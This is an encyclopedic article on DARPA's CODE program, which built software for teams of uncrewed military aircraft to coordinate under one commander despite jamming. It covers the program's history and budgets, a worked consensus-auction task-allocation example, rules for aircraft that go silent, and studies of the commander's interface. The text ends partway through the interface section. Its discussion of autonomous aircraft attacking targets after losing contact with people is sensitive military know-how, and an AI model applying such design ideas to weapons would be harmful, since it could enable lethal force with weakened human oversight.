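# DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) program

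## The problem CODE was set and how the program ran

Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) was a US military research program that ran from 2014 to 2019. It produced software that lets a group of uncrewed aircraft keep working together under one human commander while an opponent jams their radios and satellite navigation. The software was intended mainly for drones and missiles that the armed forces already had, and the program designed no aircraft of its own.

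CODE was funded and directed by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for high-risk research. DARPA's program managers define a problem, pick contractors to do most of the research, and decide after each phase whether to continue. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy, gives the agency's fiscal 2015 budget as $2.9 billion in *Highlights from the President's FY15 Department of Defense Budget Request*. CODE belonged to DARPA's Tactical Technology Office. In that office's general call for proposals, announced in spring 2014, DARPA (2014) asked for new mission capabilities, large gains in effectiveness or much cheaper systems.

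Nearly everything public about CODE comes from DARPA or from firms it paid. This matters little for names, dates and budget lines, but much more for claims about how well the software worked.

### How the military flew drones in 2014

According to DARPA's *CODE*, the program's web page, most drones needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by numerous analysts. The analysts studied the images and other data the drone sent back. All of these people worked on the ground, so commands and images had to travel by radio.

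Flying six aircraft this way takes twelve pilots and sensor operators, not counting analysts. Scott Wierzbanowski, who managed CODE at its end, gave a lower figure in DARPA (2019) of at least one operator per aircraft. By either count, the crew grows in proportion to the number of aircraft.

It also depends on the radio. A jammer transmits strong noise on the frequencies a receiver is tuned to, so that the receiver cannot pick out the intended signal. Weak jamming may leave a slow, patchy link that can carry short messages but no video, while strong jamming cuts the link altogether. Satellite navigation is easy to jam because its signals are very faint when they arrive from orbit. An aircraft that loses them and has no substitute gradually loses track of where it is.

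In a *denied environment*, an opponent blocks or degrades radio communication, satellite navigation or both. An uncrewed aircraft has *lost link* when it can no longer exchange messages with its operator. DARPA said that before CODE, an aircraft that lost its link reverted to its last programmed mission.

Flying a stored mission is sensible for a lone reconnaissance aircraft over quiet territory, since the aircraft at least does something predictable. It works poorly against mobile targets because the aircraft goes to where the target was when somebody last updated the plan, and the plan doesn't include any air-defense battery that has moved in since then.

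In January 2015, DARPA described the shortcomings of existing unmanned aircraft in a notice to industry, *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE)* (2015). It counted cruise missiles and decoys as unmanned aircraft, along with drones. Missiles flew without an operator but had little ability to adapt when the situation changed, while drones could adapt only through the people controlling them. Both worked alone at the front, without help from friendly aircraft nearby, and relied on distant systems for navigation, targeting and communication. DARPA thought that using traditional methods to make them harder to shoot down would be expensive or impossible.

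DARPA based all this on a forecast that future wars would be faster and more dangerous than those of the previous 25 years, with both sides fighting over the radio spectrum. The notice included no figures for how often drones were losing their links or how many missions jamming had spoiled.

DARPA funded two approaches to jamming. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA issues solicitation for C2E electronic warfare program for jam-resistant stealthy communications* (2014) reported on Communication in Contested Environment, a separate program for links that are hard to jam and hard to detect. CODE instead tried to make the aircraft depend less on radio links. The aircraft would still have to talk to each other, so CODE had to use short messages and work despite interruptions.

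### What DARPA asked for

DARPA called CODE's central idea *collaborative autonomy*, the ability of several uncrewed aircraft to share information, divide tasks and replan as a group while a person supervises. The person's role is *supervisory control*, which means setting goals and approving or changing plans while the machines handle the details. In CODE, a single mission commander directed the whole group.

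DARPA intended the aircraft to continuously assess their own condition and surroundings and recommend the team's next actions to the commander, who would approve or disapprove. DARPA's *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015) added a third option, sending the team to collect more data first. The same announcement set one of the program's few numerical targets, that one person should be able to command six or more aircraft at once.

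CODE existed because a commander's communications link might fail, but the commander needed that link to approve each recommendation. This conflict runs through the program's history. Somebody had to settle which decisions a person could make in advance and which the software would make after contact was lost.

DARPA argued for using a team of aircraft instead of one very capable aircraft, partly because of cost and partly because of risk. An aircraft with a long-range sensor can locate a target and guide a simpler one toward it. Several aircraft can view the same object from different angles and identify it more reliably. An aircraft that can still determine its position can help a neighbor that can't, and a large enough group can overwhelm a defense that would stop any single member. No aircraft has to carry everything, and losing one does not end the mission. Jean-Charles Ledé, the first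 program manager, compared such a team to wolves hunting in a pack with little communication.

DARPA released the formal solicitation, DARPA-BAA-14-33, in late April 2014. It was a Broad Agency Announcement (BAA), an open call in which an agency describes a problem and bidders propose solutions. Abstracts were due on 2 May and full proposals on 10 June, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA launches CODE program for UAVs to share information and work together* (2014). Bidders had about a week to submit an abstract, although DARPA had briefed industry earlier in April.

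The solicitation had four goals. DARPA wanted to show that collaborative autonomy was valuable in tactical situations and to get it to the armed forces quickly. It also wanted a framework that could extend to more kinds of mission and a way for outside researchers to contribute. The last two goals concern what other people would do with the software later, which helps explain why DARPA cared so much about its structure.

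The research itself fell into four areas:

- Autonomy for a single aircraft, covering its subsystems, equipment and flight path, in routine and abnormal conditions.
- An interface through which a mission commander could follow events, define objectives and give instructions to several aircraft simultaneously.
- Autonomy for the team, including a shared picture of the surroundings and joint plans that make use of each aircraft's strengths.
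- An open architecture, meaning published rules for how software modules fit together, suited to jamming, poor communications and bad weather.

The first and third areas are listed separately but depend on each other. A team plan is of little use if an individual aircraft cannot carry out its part when something goes wrong and nobody can help by radio.

### Three phases and two managers

CODE grew out of an earlier program called Manned-Unmanned Collaborative Autonomy, according to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014), part of the agency's annual budget submission.

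The solicitation divided the work into three phases. Phase 1 would cover analysis, design and critical technologies. It had one track for system integrators, who would assemble complete systems, and another for developers of particular technologies. Phase 2 would cover detailed design and the first flight demonstrations. Phase 3 would test the software in three series of flights, ending in a full mission.

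During Phase 1, DARPA also sought ideas from outside its own contractors. The January 2015 notice invited companies, universities and laboratories to two meetings in the Arlington, Virginia, area that March. At one, presenters would have ten minutes to describe a technology to the system integrators, plus five for questions. DARPA offered no payment for attending. The other meeting dealt with the open architecture, and only US persons representing US organizations could attend because of export rules on drone technology.

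By June 2016 DARPA had chosen Lockheed Martin and Raytheon to lead separate Phase 2 teams. DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016) named six supporting companies, all of which had held Phase 1 contracts:

- Daniel H. Wagner Associates
- Scientific Systems Company
- Smart Information Flow Technologies
- Soar Technology
- SRI International
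- Vencore Labs, doing business as Applied Communication Sciences

Ledé said then that Phase 1 had demonstrated the "potential value" of collaborative autonomy in simulation, and the two teams had chosen about 20 autonomous behaviors to develop. The announcement included no simulation scores. DARPA planned to fly one or two real aircraft alongside several virtual ones in Phase 2. If that worked, a single team would go on to Phase 3 with up to six real aircraft.

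Both teams flew at Naval Air Weapons Station China Lake in California. In January 2018, DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* announced that Raytheon alone would complete the software in Phase 3. DARPA did not publicly explain why it chose Raytheon over Lockheed Martin.

Ledé was still program manager at that point and was also acting deputy director of the Tactical Technology Office. Wierzbanowski had taken over by November 2018, when DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) quoted him as program manager. In March 2019, Ledé was technical advisor for autonomy at the Air Force Research Laboratory, one of the organizations DARPA was keeping informed about CODE.

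The final demonstration took place in February 2019 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA ended its part of the program that year and transferred the software to Naval Air Systems Command.

In its March 2014 budget document, DARPA expected the first software release to fly in fiscal 2015, which ended in September 2015. That date was probably unrealistic within weeks of publication, since the April 2014 solicitation put flight demonstrations in Phase 2, after a first phase lasting until early 2016. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2015) moved the flights to fiscal 2016, and DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) still listed them as planned for fiscal 2017, an apparent slip of two years when measured from the first budget date.

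The program ran only somewhat later than the solicitation planned. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that Phase 2 was to run from early to mid-2017 and Phase 3 from mid-2017 to the end of 2018. The early 2017 start may be a misprint for early 2016, since it leaves a year empty after Phase 1. DARPA announced its Phase 3 choice about half a year after the phase's planned start, and the final demonstration took place about two months after the planned finish.

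### What the program cost

The 2014 solicitation set aside $14.3 million for contractors in Phase 1, $15 million in Phase 2 and $25 million in Phase 3, a total of $54.3 million. DARPA's yearly budget lines for CODE add up to more than twice that, about $125.4 million.

Each fiscal year appears in three successive budget documents, because each annual exhibit covers the year just finished, the year in progress and the year for which DARPA is requesting money. The amount listed for a given year is first a request, then an estimate, and finally a past-year figure, which is the closest these documents come to an actual amount. US fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2019 ran from October 2018 to September 2019.

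The first column below comes from the exhibit in which DARPA requested each sum, and the other two come from the exhibits of the following two years. The figures are from six editions of DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2014, 2015, 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2019). A dash means that none of the six gives a figure.

| Fiscal year | Requested ($ million) | Estimated during the year ($ million) | Past-year figure ($ million) |
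|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | 8.000 | 8.000 |
| 2015 | 15.000 | 25.000 | 19.000 |
| 2016 | 27.043 | 28.543 | 28.543 |
| 2017 | 29.027 | 29.027 | 28.780 |
| 2018 | 30.106 | 30.106 | 30.074 |
| 2019 | 8.000 | 11.000 | – |
| 2020 | none | – | – |

The past-year figures for 2014 to 2018 total $114.4 million. The remaining $11 million is an estimate for fiscal 2019 that DARPA made in March 2019, partway through that year. The February 2018 exhibit lists $28.780 million for fiscal 2017, $30.106 million for fiscal 2018 and $8.000 million for fiscal 2019, but only the first figure is for a completed year. The $8 million was a request, which DARPA later raised by $3 million. DARPA also moved the final demonstration from its fiscal 2018 plans to its fiscal 2019 plans.

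The $54 million and $125 million figures need not cover the same costs, so the gap between them does not show an overrun. The $54 million is what DARPA told bidders they could expect to share, before it had signed any contracts. The $125 million comes from the budget line, which pays for the program as a whole. In the budget exhibits, DARPA listed work that could easily have fallen outside the phase contracts, such as fitting the test aircraft with computers and radios, and independent modeling to check the final software. The flights also used a test network from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which was not one of the eight Phase 2 companies.

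Funding for fiscal 2014 and 2015, mostly Phase 1, totaled $27 million, against a planned $14.3 million. The gap was by far the widest in fiscal 2016 and 2017, when funding totaled $57.3 million against $15 million planned for Phase 2. Funding for the last two years totaled $41.1 million, against a planned $25 million. These comparisons are rough because Phase 1 continued into fiscal 2016 and agencies can commit research money over two years.

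Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Lockheed Martin would receive $7.4 million for Phase 2, just under half of the $15 million planned for the phase. If Raytheon's award was about the same size, the two lead contracts together stayed close to the plan, even though the budget line ran at nearly four times the planned amount. The magazine also put total investment in the program so far at $11.7 million. That cannot be right for CODE as a whole, because DARPA's budget lines had already reached $27 million by the end of fiscal 2015. The figure was more likely the running total of Lockheed Martin's contract, which would mean about $4.3 million for Phase 1.

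DARPA's exhibits do not show how the CODE budget line was divided among contractors, test ranges and government laboratories, so it is unknown how much of the $71 million difference went to extra contract work and how much to costs that the solicitation never included.

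## How the software was designed to work

CODE's main product was an *autonomy engine*, onboard software that turns goals and sensor data into commands for an aircraft's autopilot. DARPA has not published the software or a full description of it. Its announcements outline the design, and a paper from the test program and some Phase 1 contractors' plans add some details. Most of this material describes what people intended to build. Details of Lockheed Martin's Phase 2 software may not apply to Raytheon's, and vice versa.

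### One cycle of the software

During a mission, each aircraft assesses itself and its surroundings and sends the others a summary. The group then divides up the tasks, and each aircraft plans its own share. When something important changes, the aircraft repeat these steps.

*The DARPA CODE White Force Network* (Scheidt, Lutz and Sturim, 2017) describes three things an autonomous system has to reason about: the outside world, its own place in that world, and its internal parts. The system has to both perceive and act in each case. For example, a drone might locate an air-defense battery and avoid it, work out its own position and correct its course, or detect a failed camera and switch to another sensor.

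When jamming blocks satellite navigation, an aircraft falls back on inertial navigation, which adds up the accelerations and turns that onboard instruments measure. Small errors accumulate, so the aircraft's estimate of its position drifts. It then also misplaces the targets it detects, because it measures their locations relative to its own. Scheidt and colleagues listed recognizing and managing the loss of satellite navigation among the key abilities that CODE pursued.

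The aircraft combine their findings into a shared picture. Daniel H. Wagner Associates, one of the supporting companies, planned a way to do this with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). JPL Robotics' *DECODE Autonomy and Simulation* outlines the plan. Suppose two aircraft each report a truck, and the reported positions are 300 meters apart. There could be two trucks, or one truck and a measurement error. A technique called multiple hypothesis data fusion assigns a probability to each possibility and keeps both until later reports show which is correct. Wagner wanted to distribute this work among the aircraft, with no central computer. Other algorithms would send the most useful information first when a link could not carry everything.

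Wagner had proposed a similar plan about five years before CODE. *Decentralized and Autonomous Data Fusion Service (DADFS)* (2009), a project summary from the Navy's Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) program, describes keeping a copy of a common picture on every vehicle and synchronizing the copies over limited and intermittent links. Neither plan included test results, and it is unclear how much of Wagner's work reached the final software.

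Next, the group divides the tasks. In an example DARPA gave in 2016, the commander circles some aircraft on a display and tells them to search an area. The software makes those aircraft a sub-team, splits the search among them, and reassigns their previous tasks to the other aircraft.

Each aircraft then plans a route and decides where to point its sensors. The autopilot still flies the aircraft, keeping it stable and taking it to each waypoint. According to DARPA, CODE controlled direction, altitude, speed and sensors in the Phase 2 flights. A typical test included obstacles to avoid and points of interest where the aircraft might circle to gather information.

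The group replans according to what it has lost. If an aircraft goes down, the others have to take over all its tasks. An aircraft with a broken camera can no longer search, but it may still be able to relay messages. If the link to the commander fails, the aircraft keep the aims of the existing plan and go on dividing the work among themselves. Besides the likely loss of communications, Scheidt and colleagues argued for letting the software replan because the mission would be too complex for a person to respond fast enough, a reason that would apply even with a perfect link.

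The cycle depends on radio contact between the aircraft, even when they have lost contact with the commander. Jamming that cuts off the commander may not cut off nearby aircraft, because signals weaken with the square of the distance they travel and stronger signals are harder to jam. With identical transmitters and a clear line of sight, a signal from an aircraft 5 kilometers away is 400 times as strong as one from a ground station 100 kilometers away. The test aircraft also carried mesh radios, which relay each other's messages, so two aircraft that cannot reach each other directly can communicate through a third. Strong jamming nearby can still cut these links.

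### Short reports instead of video

CODE's aircraft mainly need to tell each other what they have found and what they plan to do, which takes far less data than the live video an operator usually needs to fly a drone by remote control. To illustrate with assumed round numbers, a video stream might use 2,000,000 bits per second. A 200-byte report can hold a target's type, position, speed, time of detection and margin of error, and sending one every second uses 1,600 bits per second, so one video stream uses as much data as 1,250 streams of reports. Addressing, encryption and repeated messages would increase the data sent, but even at ten times the size, 125 streams of reports would use no more than one video.

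In the January 2015 notice, DARPA also wanted the aircraft to adapt the content of their messages to the situation and to how closely they were collaborating. Two aircraft tracking the same moving truck need far more frequent and exact updates from each other than two searching separate valleys.

DARPA often said that CODE should reduce bandwidth, but it gave no target in bits per second in its announcements. When it later reported that the aircraft had worked together "with minimal communication", it gave no data rate either, so outsiders cannot tell how much the aircraft communicated.

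The drawback of short reports is that each aircraft has to recognize objects on board. If one aircraft's software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, its teammates receive the wrong label without the picture that would expose the mistake. Viewing the object from several angles helps, as DARPA intended, unless the aircraft all make the same error. A commander who wants to check the label needs at least a still image, and a 50-kilobyte image takes as much data as 250 of these reports.

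### Behaviors and plays

The Phase 2 teams chose roughly 20 autonomous behaviors, but DARPA did not list them. Its announcements mention activities that probably correspond to some of them, such as searching, locating a target precisely, relaying information, helping a teammate navigate, and attacking both planned targets and *pop-up targets*, which appear unexpectedly during the mission. DARPA planned to implement only an initial subset of the behaviors in Phase 2. The number of behaviors in the finished software is not public.

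Ledé told DARPA in 2019 that CODE's concept was "play-based tactics", which made it relatively easy to create new tactics for new missions. A *play* is a named, reusable group tactic that a person can call up, much as a coach calls a play in a game. A search play might have blanks for the area, the number of aircraft and what to do when one of them finds something. The commander fills these in, and the software works out where each aircraft flies.

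The idea was well over a decade old by then. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) aimed to help one or a few people supervise teams of unmanned vehicles, possibly while flying their own aircraft. Miller and Funk worked at Smart Information Flow Technologies, which later took part in CODE. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* argued that people should delegate to such vehicles instead of controlling every movement, and described five ways of delegating. One is to state a goal, such as finding a launcher, and leave the method open. Calling a play also sets the general method, so the person has a better idea of what the vehicles will do. The company's earlier work probably influenced CODE's plays, though DARPA did not explain the connection.

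A separate Navy design shows how a library of tactics might be organized. Giles (2018), in *Mission-Based Architecture for Swarm Composability*, divided missions into phases, tactics, plays and algorithms. Her 16 tactics include tracking, relaying communications, checking the damage after an attack and two kinds of search. She applied the scheme to disaster relief, the interception of smugglers at sea and a battle between drone swarms. A play is a component of a tactic in her scheme, whereas Ledé used the two words almost interchangeably.

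Plays save time because people can prepare and test them beforehand. But a library of plays covers only the situations its writers thought of, and an opponent who sees the same play often enough can prepare for it. Similarly, Scheidt and colleagues argued that an enemy is likely to study how an autonomous system behaves and invent responses that statistical tests would miss.

DARPA also wanted a team to be able to recruit CODE-equipped aircraft from friendly forces nearby. A team that had lost its only long-range sensor could then borrow one. The technical task looks like adding a member and dividing the tasks again, but command is harder because the borrowed aircraft already has a mission and perhaps a different commander. DARPA's 2016 announcement did not explain who would release the aircraft, or whether the software could release it when neither commander was reachable.

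### Dividing four search areas among three aircraft

The method CODE's aircraft used to negotiate their tasks is not public. The following illustration uses made-up numbers and a simplified form of the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA). *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) presents CBBA as a way for vehicles to divide tasks without a central planner.

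CBBA alternates between two phases. Each aircraft first builds an ordered list of tasks by itself, adding the best-scoring task at each step. The aircraft then exchange bids and resolve conflicts. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026) formally defines the aim as maximizing the sum of *S*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ) over all aircraft, where *S*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ) is the score aircraft *i* earns by following path *p*ᵢ. No task may appear on two paths, and no path may exceed a set length.

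Suppose three aircraft are spread along a straight coast, with positions measured in minutes of flight from one end. A is at 0, B at 12 and C at 30. They have to search Area 1 at 4, Area 2 at 10, Area 3 at 18 and Area 4 at 27. An aircraft's bid for an area is the minute at which it would arrive there after visiting the areas already on its list, and the lowest bid wins. For simplicity, searching takes no time and each aircraft adds new areas to the end of its list.

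| Aircraft | Order of its first list | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Area 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 10 | 18 | 27 |
| B | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 8 | 2 | 22 | 31 |
| C | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 26 | 20 | 12 | 3 |

After the first exchange, A wins Area 1, B wins Area 2, and C wins Areas 3 and 4. B has lost Area 1, so it must also withdraw its bids for Areas 3 and 4, which were based on a detour through Area 1. When B rebuilds its list, it can fly straight from Area 2 to Area 3 and arrive at minute 10. That beats C's bid of 12, so C gives up Area 3. None of the three can improve on the remaining bids, so the auction ends. A searches Area 1, B searches Areas 2 and 3, and C searches Area 4, with the last arrival at minute 10.

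*Decentralizing Coordination in Open Vehicle Fleets for Scalable and Dynamic Task Allocation* (2024) notes that the single-task version of the algorithm reaches the same answer as a central planner that repeatedly picks the earliest available arrival, when the network is fixed and the vehicles resolve conflicts synchronously. Picking the best option at each step is quick but does not always give the best overall plan.

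If B crashes just after the auction, A and C stop receiving its messages, wait for an agreed period and delete its bids. A then takes Area 2, which it can reach at minute 10, after Area 1, and C takes Area 3, which it can reach at minute 12, after Area 4. The search finishes two minutes later than planned. If they reassign the areas within three minutes, neither has reached its first area yet, so the wait adds no further delay.

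### When the group splits

In the next case, all three aircraft are still flying, but jamming cuts communication between C and the other two just after the original auction. The software on either side can't detect any difference between this and a crash.

If each side treats the missing aircraft as lost, B adds Area 4 to its list and arrives there at minute 19, although C searched it at minute 3. C then searches Areas 3, 2 and 1, at minutes 12, 20 and 26. The group makes eight visits to four areas. B and C also meet head-on at minute 11, and neither one's plan accounts for the other.

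The opposite rule is to assume that a silent aircraft is still doing its job. The aircraft then all keep to the agreed plan and don't duplicate work. But if C is shot down on the way to Area 4, A and B can't tell, so neither searches the area in its place.

When an aircraft goes silent, the others cannot tell whether it has been lost or is only out of contact, so no rule for responding to silence is right in both cases. The better choice depends on which mistake would do more harm. Searching an area twice mostly wastes fuel, so treating silence as a loss is reasonable if the aircraft keep to different altitudes. Attacking a target twice could waste a scarce missile or hit people who have arrived since the first strike. Someone has to choose the rule before takeoff, and may choose a different one for each kind of task.

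Lost messages can cause this kind of trouble even without a permanent split. If B's winning bid for Area 3 never reaches C, both aircraft fly there. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) reports that earlier studies of an asynchronous form of CBBA found both duplicate and unassigned tasks when messages went missing. In that form, vehicles exchange bids without waiting for a common round. Johnson, Ponda and colleagues developed it further in *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments* (2011).

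Lost messages do more harm when robots plan further ahead. *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026) compared task lists of different lengths with and without message loss. With asynchronous CBBA, message loss raised the robots' total effort by 19.7% when each robot could list one task at a time, and by 64.7% when it could list 12. The best list length fell from 12 tasks with perfect communication to two when messages were lost. Another method still did best with 12, so the right length depends on the algorithm.

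It is easier for aircraft to agree on who does which task than to agree on everything about the situation. In *Consensus-based auctions for decentralized task assignment*, Brunet (2008) had vehicles agree on task assignments without first agreeing on the situation. The alternative is for every aircraft to have the same information and compute the same plan from it. *Task Allocation for Autonomous Machines using Computational Intelligence and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that when communication is limited, the aircraft plan from different information and their plans conflict.

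CBBA can work over intermittent links, provided the links available over a period together connect the whole group. *CC-OPI* (2026) notes that with less communication than that, the quality of the plans drops substantially. *Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) adds that the bidding messages can become a bottleneck for large groups or on slow links, and proposes choosing more carefully when to send them.

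CODE's designers had to deal with these problems, but their solutions are not public. Besides the task-allocation method, DARPA has not released the algorithms for combining sensor reports, planning routes and replanning, or the rule for treating a silent aircraft as lost. It is also unclear whether CODE used machine learning. Scheidt and colleagues thought that autonomous systems facing a clever enemy needed components that learn, but did not mention any in CODE.

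### Open standards and moving to other aircraft

Many of the existing aircraft that DARPA hoped to upgrade have their own computers, control stations and message formats. Connecting five autonomy programs directly to ten types of aircraft could take 50 adapters. If they all used a common format, each program and each type of aircraft would need only one adapter, for a total of 15.

In 2016 DARPA named four emerging standards as the basis for CODE's open architectures. The source for the NATO message format in the last row of the table is Scheidt and colleagues' account of the Phase 2 test aircraft.

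| Standard | Main users | What it standardizes |
|---|---|---|
| Future Airborne Capability Environment (FACE) | US Army and Navy | How software modules connect to each other and to an aircraft's computer |
| Unmanned Control Segment (UCS) | US Army and Navy | The software services inside control stations for uncrewed vehicles |
| Open Mission Systems (OMS) | US Air Force | How an aircraft's mission software connects to sensors, weapons and other equipment |
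| Common Mission Command and Control (CMCC) | US Air Force | Ground systems that can control missions by different types of aircraft |
| STANAG 4586 | NATO members | Messages between a control station and an uncrewed aircraft |

The standards cover different connections, so a piece of software may need several of them. FACE, for example, helps software run on a new computer but does not define autopilot commands, such as a left turn. DARPA chose both Air Force and Navy standards, presumably because it would have been hard to persuade the Navy to adopt an architecture that suited only the Air Force. For radio messages, DARPA's architecture team also looked at Link 16, a military data link that US and allied forces already used.

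NATO wrote STANAG 4586 mainly for ground stations that control aircraft by radio. CODE used the standard's messages inside the aircraft, with the autonomy engine in place of the ground station. During Phase 2, a small onboard computer translated each command into the format of the Piccolo, the commercial autopilot in the test drones, and translated information about the aircraft's state back into the standard's format. Engineers could then move CODE to another aircraft by writing a new translator, without rebuilding the autonomy engine or altering the autopilot.

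Scheidt and colleagues said the translation also made the tests safer, because stray commands from CODE could not reach the autopilot directly. This was useful for experimental software, which engineers could change between flights without touching the programs that kept the aircraft flying.

The planner needs data on how fast each type of aircraft flies, how tightly it turns and how far its sensors reach, which a common message format does not provide. In the worked example, B wins Area 3 because its estimated arrival is at minute 10. If B actually needs 15 minutes, C should have taken the area, and the auction assigns it to the wrong aircraft even though every message arrived intact.

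Ledé said in 2019 that CODE was easy to move between computers and vehicles, including crewed aircraft and ground vehicles. Two integrations partly support this: the team had added autonomy algorithms from outside developers by November 2018, and General Atomics flew the software on its Avenger drone in 2020 (Ball, 2020, *DARPA CODE Autonomy Engine Demonstrated on Avenger UAS*). But integration still took routine work in Phase 2, despite the standards. Scheidt and colleagues counted constant changes to operating systems and computer settings among the biggest challenges, and the team struggled to keep firewalls and network ports consistent until the end of the phase. DARPA called CODE a low-cost upgrade, but its announcements included no price per aircraft or estimate of the labor needed to adapt the software to a new aircraft type.

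## Simulation and studies of the operator's interface

CODE needed one person to command six or more aircraft, so it depended on the commander's display as much as on the software aboard the aircraft. DARPA has published no measurements of how well the display worked. The best evidence comes from experiments on other systems, in which people supervised from four to more than two hundred vehicles.

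The program's own simulations took place in Phase 1. Ledé said they showed the potential value of collaborative autonomy but gave no scores. DARPA also did not describe the simulated missions, the number of aircraft or what it compared the team with. A convincing test would compare the targets found and aircraft lost on the same missions with and without collaboration. DARPA may well have done this, but without the numbers, outsiders can tell only that the results satisfied DARPA enough to pay for Phase 2.

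### The prototype interface

In 2016 Ledé reported excellent progress on the interface. The prototype gave the commander a map showing the team's status and the tactical situation, along with the current plan and some alternatives. In DARPA's search example, the commander would use it like this:

1. The commander circles some of the aircraft on the display and says, "This is Group 1."
2. The commander circles part of the map and says, "Group 1 search this area."
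3. The software divides the search within the group and reassigns the group's previous tasks.
4. The display shows the new plan, including its possible effects on other mission objectives.
5. Depending on rules set before the mission, the software either carries out the plan or waits for the commander's approval.

The commander draws two circles and speaks two short sentences, whether the group has two aircraft or ten. If each aircraft were controlled individually, every additional one would need its own route.

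Step 4 matters because the search takes aircraft away from other tasks. If Group 1 includes the only aircraft watching a road, the commander needs to know that before approving the plan. Too much detail would be as bad as too little, since nobody can read six complete flight plans during a mission. *Mission management in human autonomy teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich) addresses the same problem for fighter pilots who manage several drones from the cockpit. It arranges a plan's properties in a hierarchy so that the display can show the level of detail the pilot needs at that moment. Like the work on CODE's prototype, the paper presents a design and doesn't show that pilots make better decisions with it.

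Speech may have been the weakest part of the prototype. Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT), one of the CODE companies, later built a virtual-reality interface for another DARPA program, OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) reported in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* that SIFT had planned to rely heavily on speech but dropped it after repeated failures in the field. They blamed an aging recognition engine, uneven microphones and noisy rooms. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, but command posts are still noisy, and commanders also have to talk to other people.

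DARPA did not publish the approval rules in step 5. One such rule might let the software start any search immediately unless that would take an aircraft from a high-priority task, in which case the commander must approve it. If the link to the commander fails while the software is waiting for approval, it needs another rule, such as dropping the proposal or going ahead after two minutes.

### Approving plans in advance

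*A human-system interface with contingency planning for collaborative operations*, a paper from a January 2017 American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) conference, presented a system called SuperC3DE. The system combined a supervisor's display with *contingency plans*, which are approved in advance for use if a stated event occurs, such as a lost link.

SuperC3DE was meant for one operator supervising several teams of aircraft in denied or contested airspace. Its display had to give the operator detailed control and a way to follow the plan's progress without causing overload. While the operator could still communicate with the aircraft, a planning tool would search for contingency plans, and the operator would approve several of them. These prior approvals would give the aircraft more freedom to act after losing contact.

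Suppose the main plan sends four aircraft to search a valley. The operator might also approve a plan for searching it with three, and another for moving to the next valley if an air-defense battery appears. If a battery appears after the link fails, the aircraft can switch plans without further approval.

The designers worked through an imaginary mission and had subject matter experts carry out formative evaluations, which are done during design to find faults while they are still easy to fix. Experts can point out a confusing symbol or a missing option, but their comments do not measure how many aircraft an operator can handle or how often an approved plan is wrong. The paper's abstract does not give the experts' conclusions.

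CODE may have funded SuperC3DE, but the public evidence does not establish this. SuperC3DE addresses nearly the same problem as CODE, the date fits, and several companies had developed supporting technology under Phase 1 contracts. However, the abstract refers only to research by "the U.S. military" and does not mention CODE or a funder.

### Why a person cannot approve every case

Advance approval soon becomes difficult because the number of possible combinations of events grows quickly. Suppose a planner considers five events that may or may not happen during a mission: an aircraft is lost, satellite navigation fails, the target moves, a new air-defense battery appears, and a camera breaks. These give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. In general, *n* independent yes-or-no events give 2ⁿ combinations, so ten events give 1,024.

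If a commander spends 30 seconds on each combination, five events take 16 minutes and ten take about eight and a half hours. Real missions have even more combinations, because it also matters which aircraft is lost and when.

Planning only for the more likely combinations reduces the work. If each of ten events independently has a 10% chance of happening, 93% of missions will have no more than two of them. Covering those missions takes 56 plans (one for no events, ten for single events and 45 for pairs), or 28 minutes of work. However, the events are unlikely to be independent in a war. An opponent who starts jamming may also turn on hidden radars and shoot at the aircraft, so several events could happen together while the commander cannot communicate with them.

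The practical alternative is to approve rules. Ten events might need only ten rules, such as "if an aircraft is lost, the nearest one takes over its search" and "stay 30 kilometers from any new air-defense battery." The software combines the rules as events occur, so nobody has to list all 1,024 cases.

The rules can also conflict with each other. If the lost aircraft was searching 20 kilometers from a new battery, the first rule sends a replacement there and the second forbids it. Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict like this, so the commander must also decide which rule takes priority. Someone who understands each rule separately may still not foresee what two of them produce together. Before takeoff, software can run thousands of simulated missions and show the commander the few in which rules conflict.

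### People guiding an automated planner

Every approval step takes time, so it matters whether a person's involvement improves the plan. Cummings, How and colleagues tested this a few years before CODE began, in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*. Their vehicles divided tasks using CBBA, the auction method in the earlier worked example. The US Office of Naval Research funded the work.

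Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to find moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones. Participants identified targets, approved weapon launches and answered text messages. They could also order a search of any area they thought the software was neglecting.

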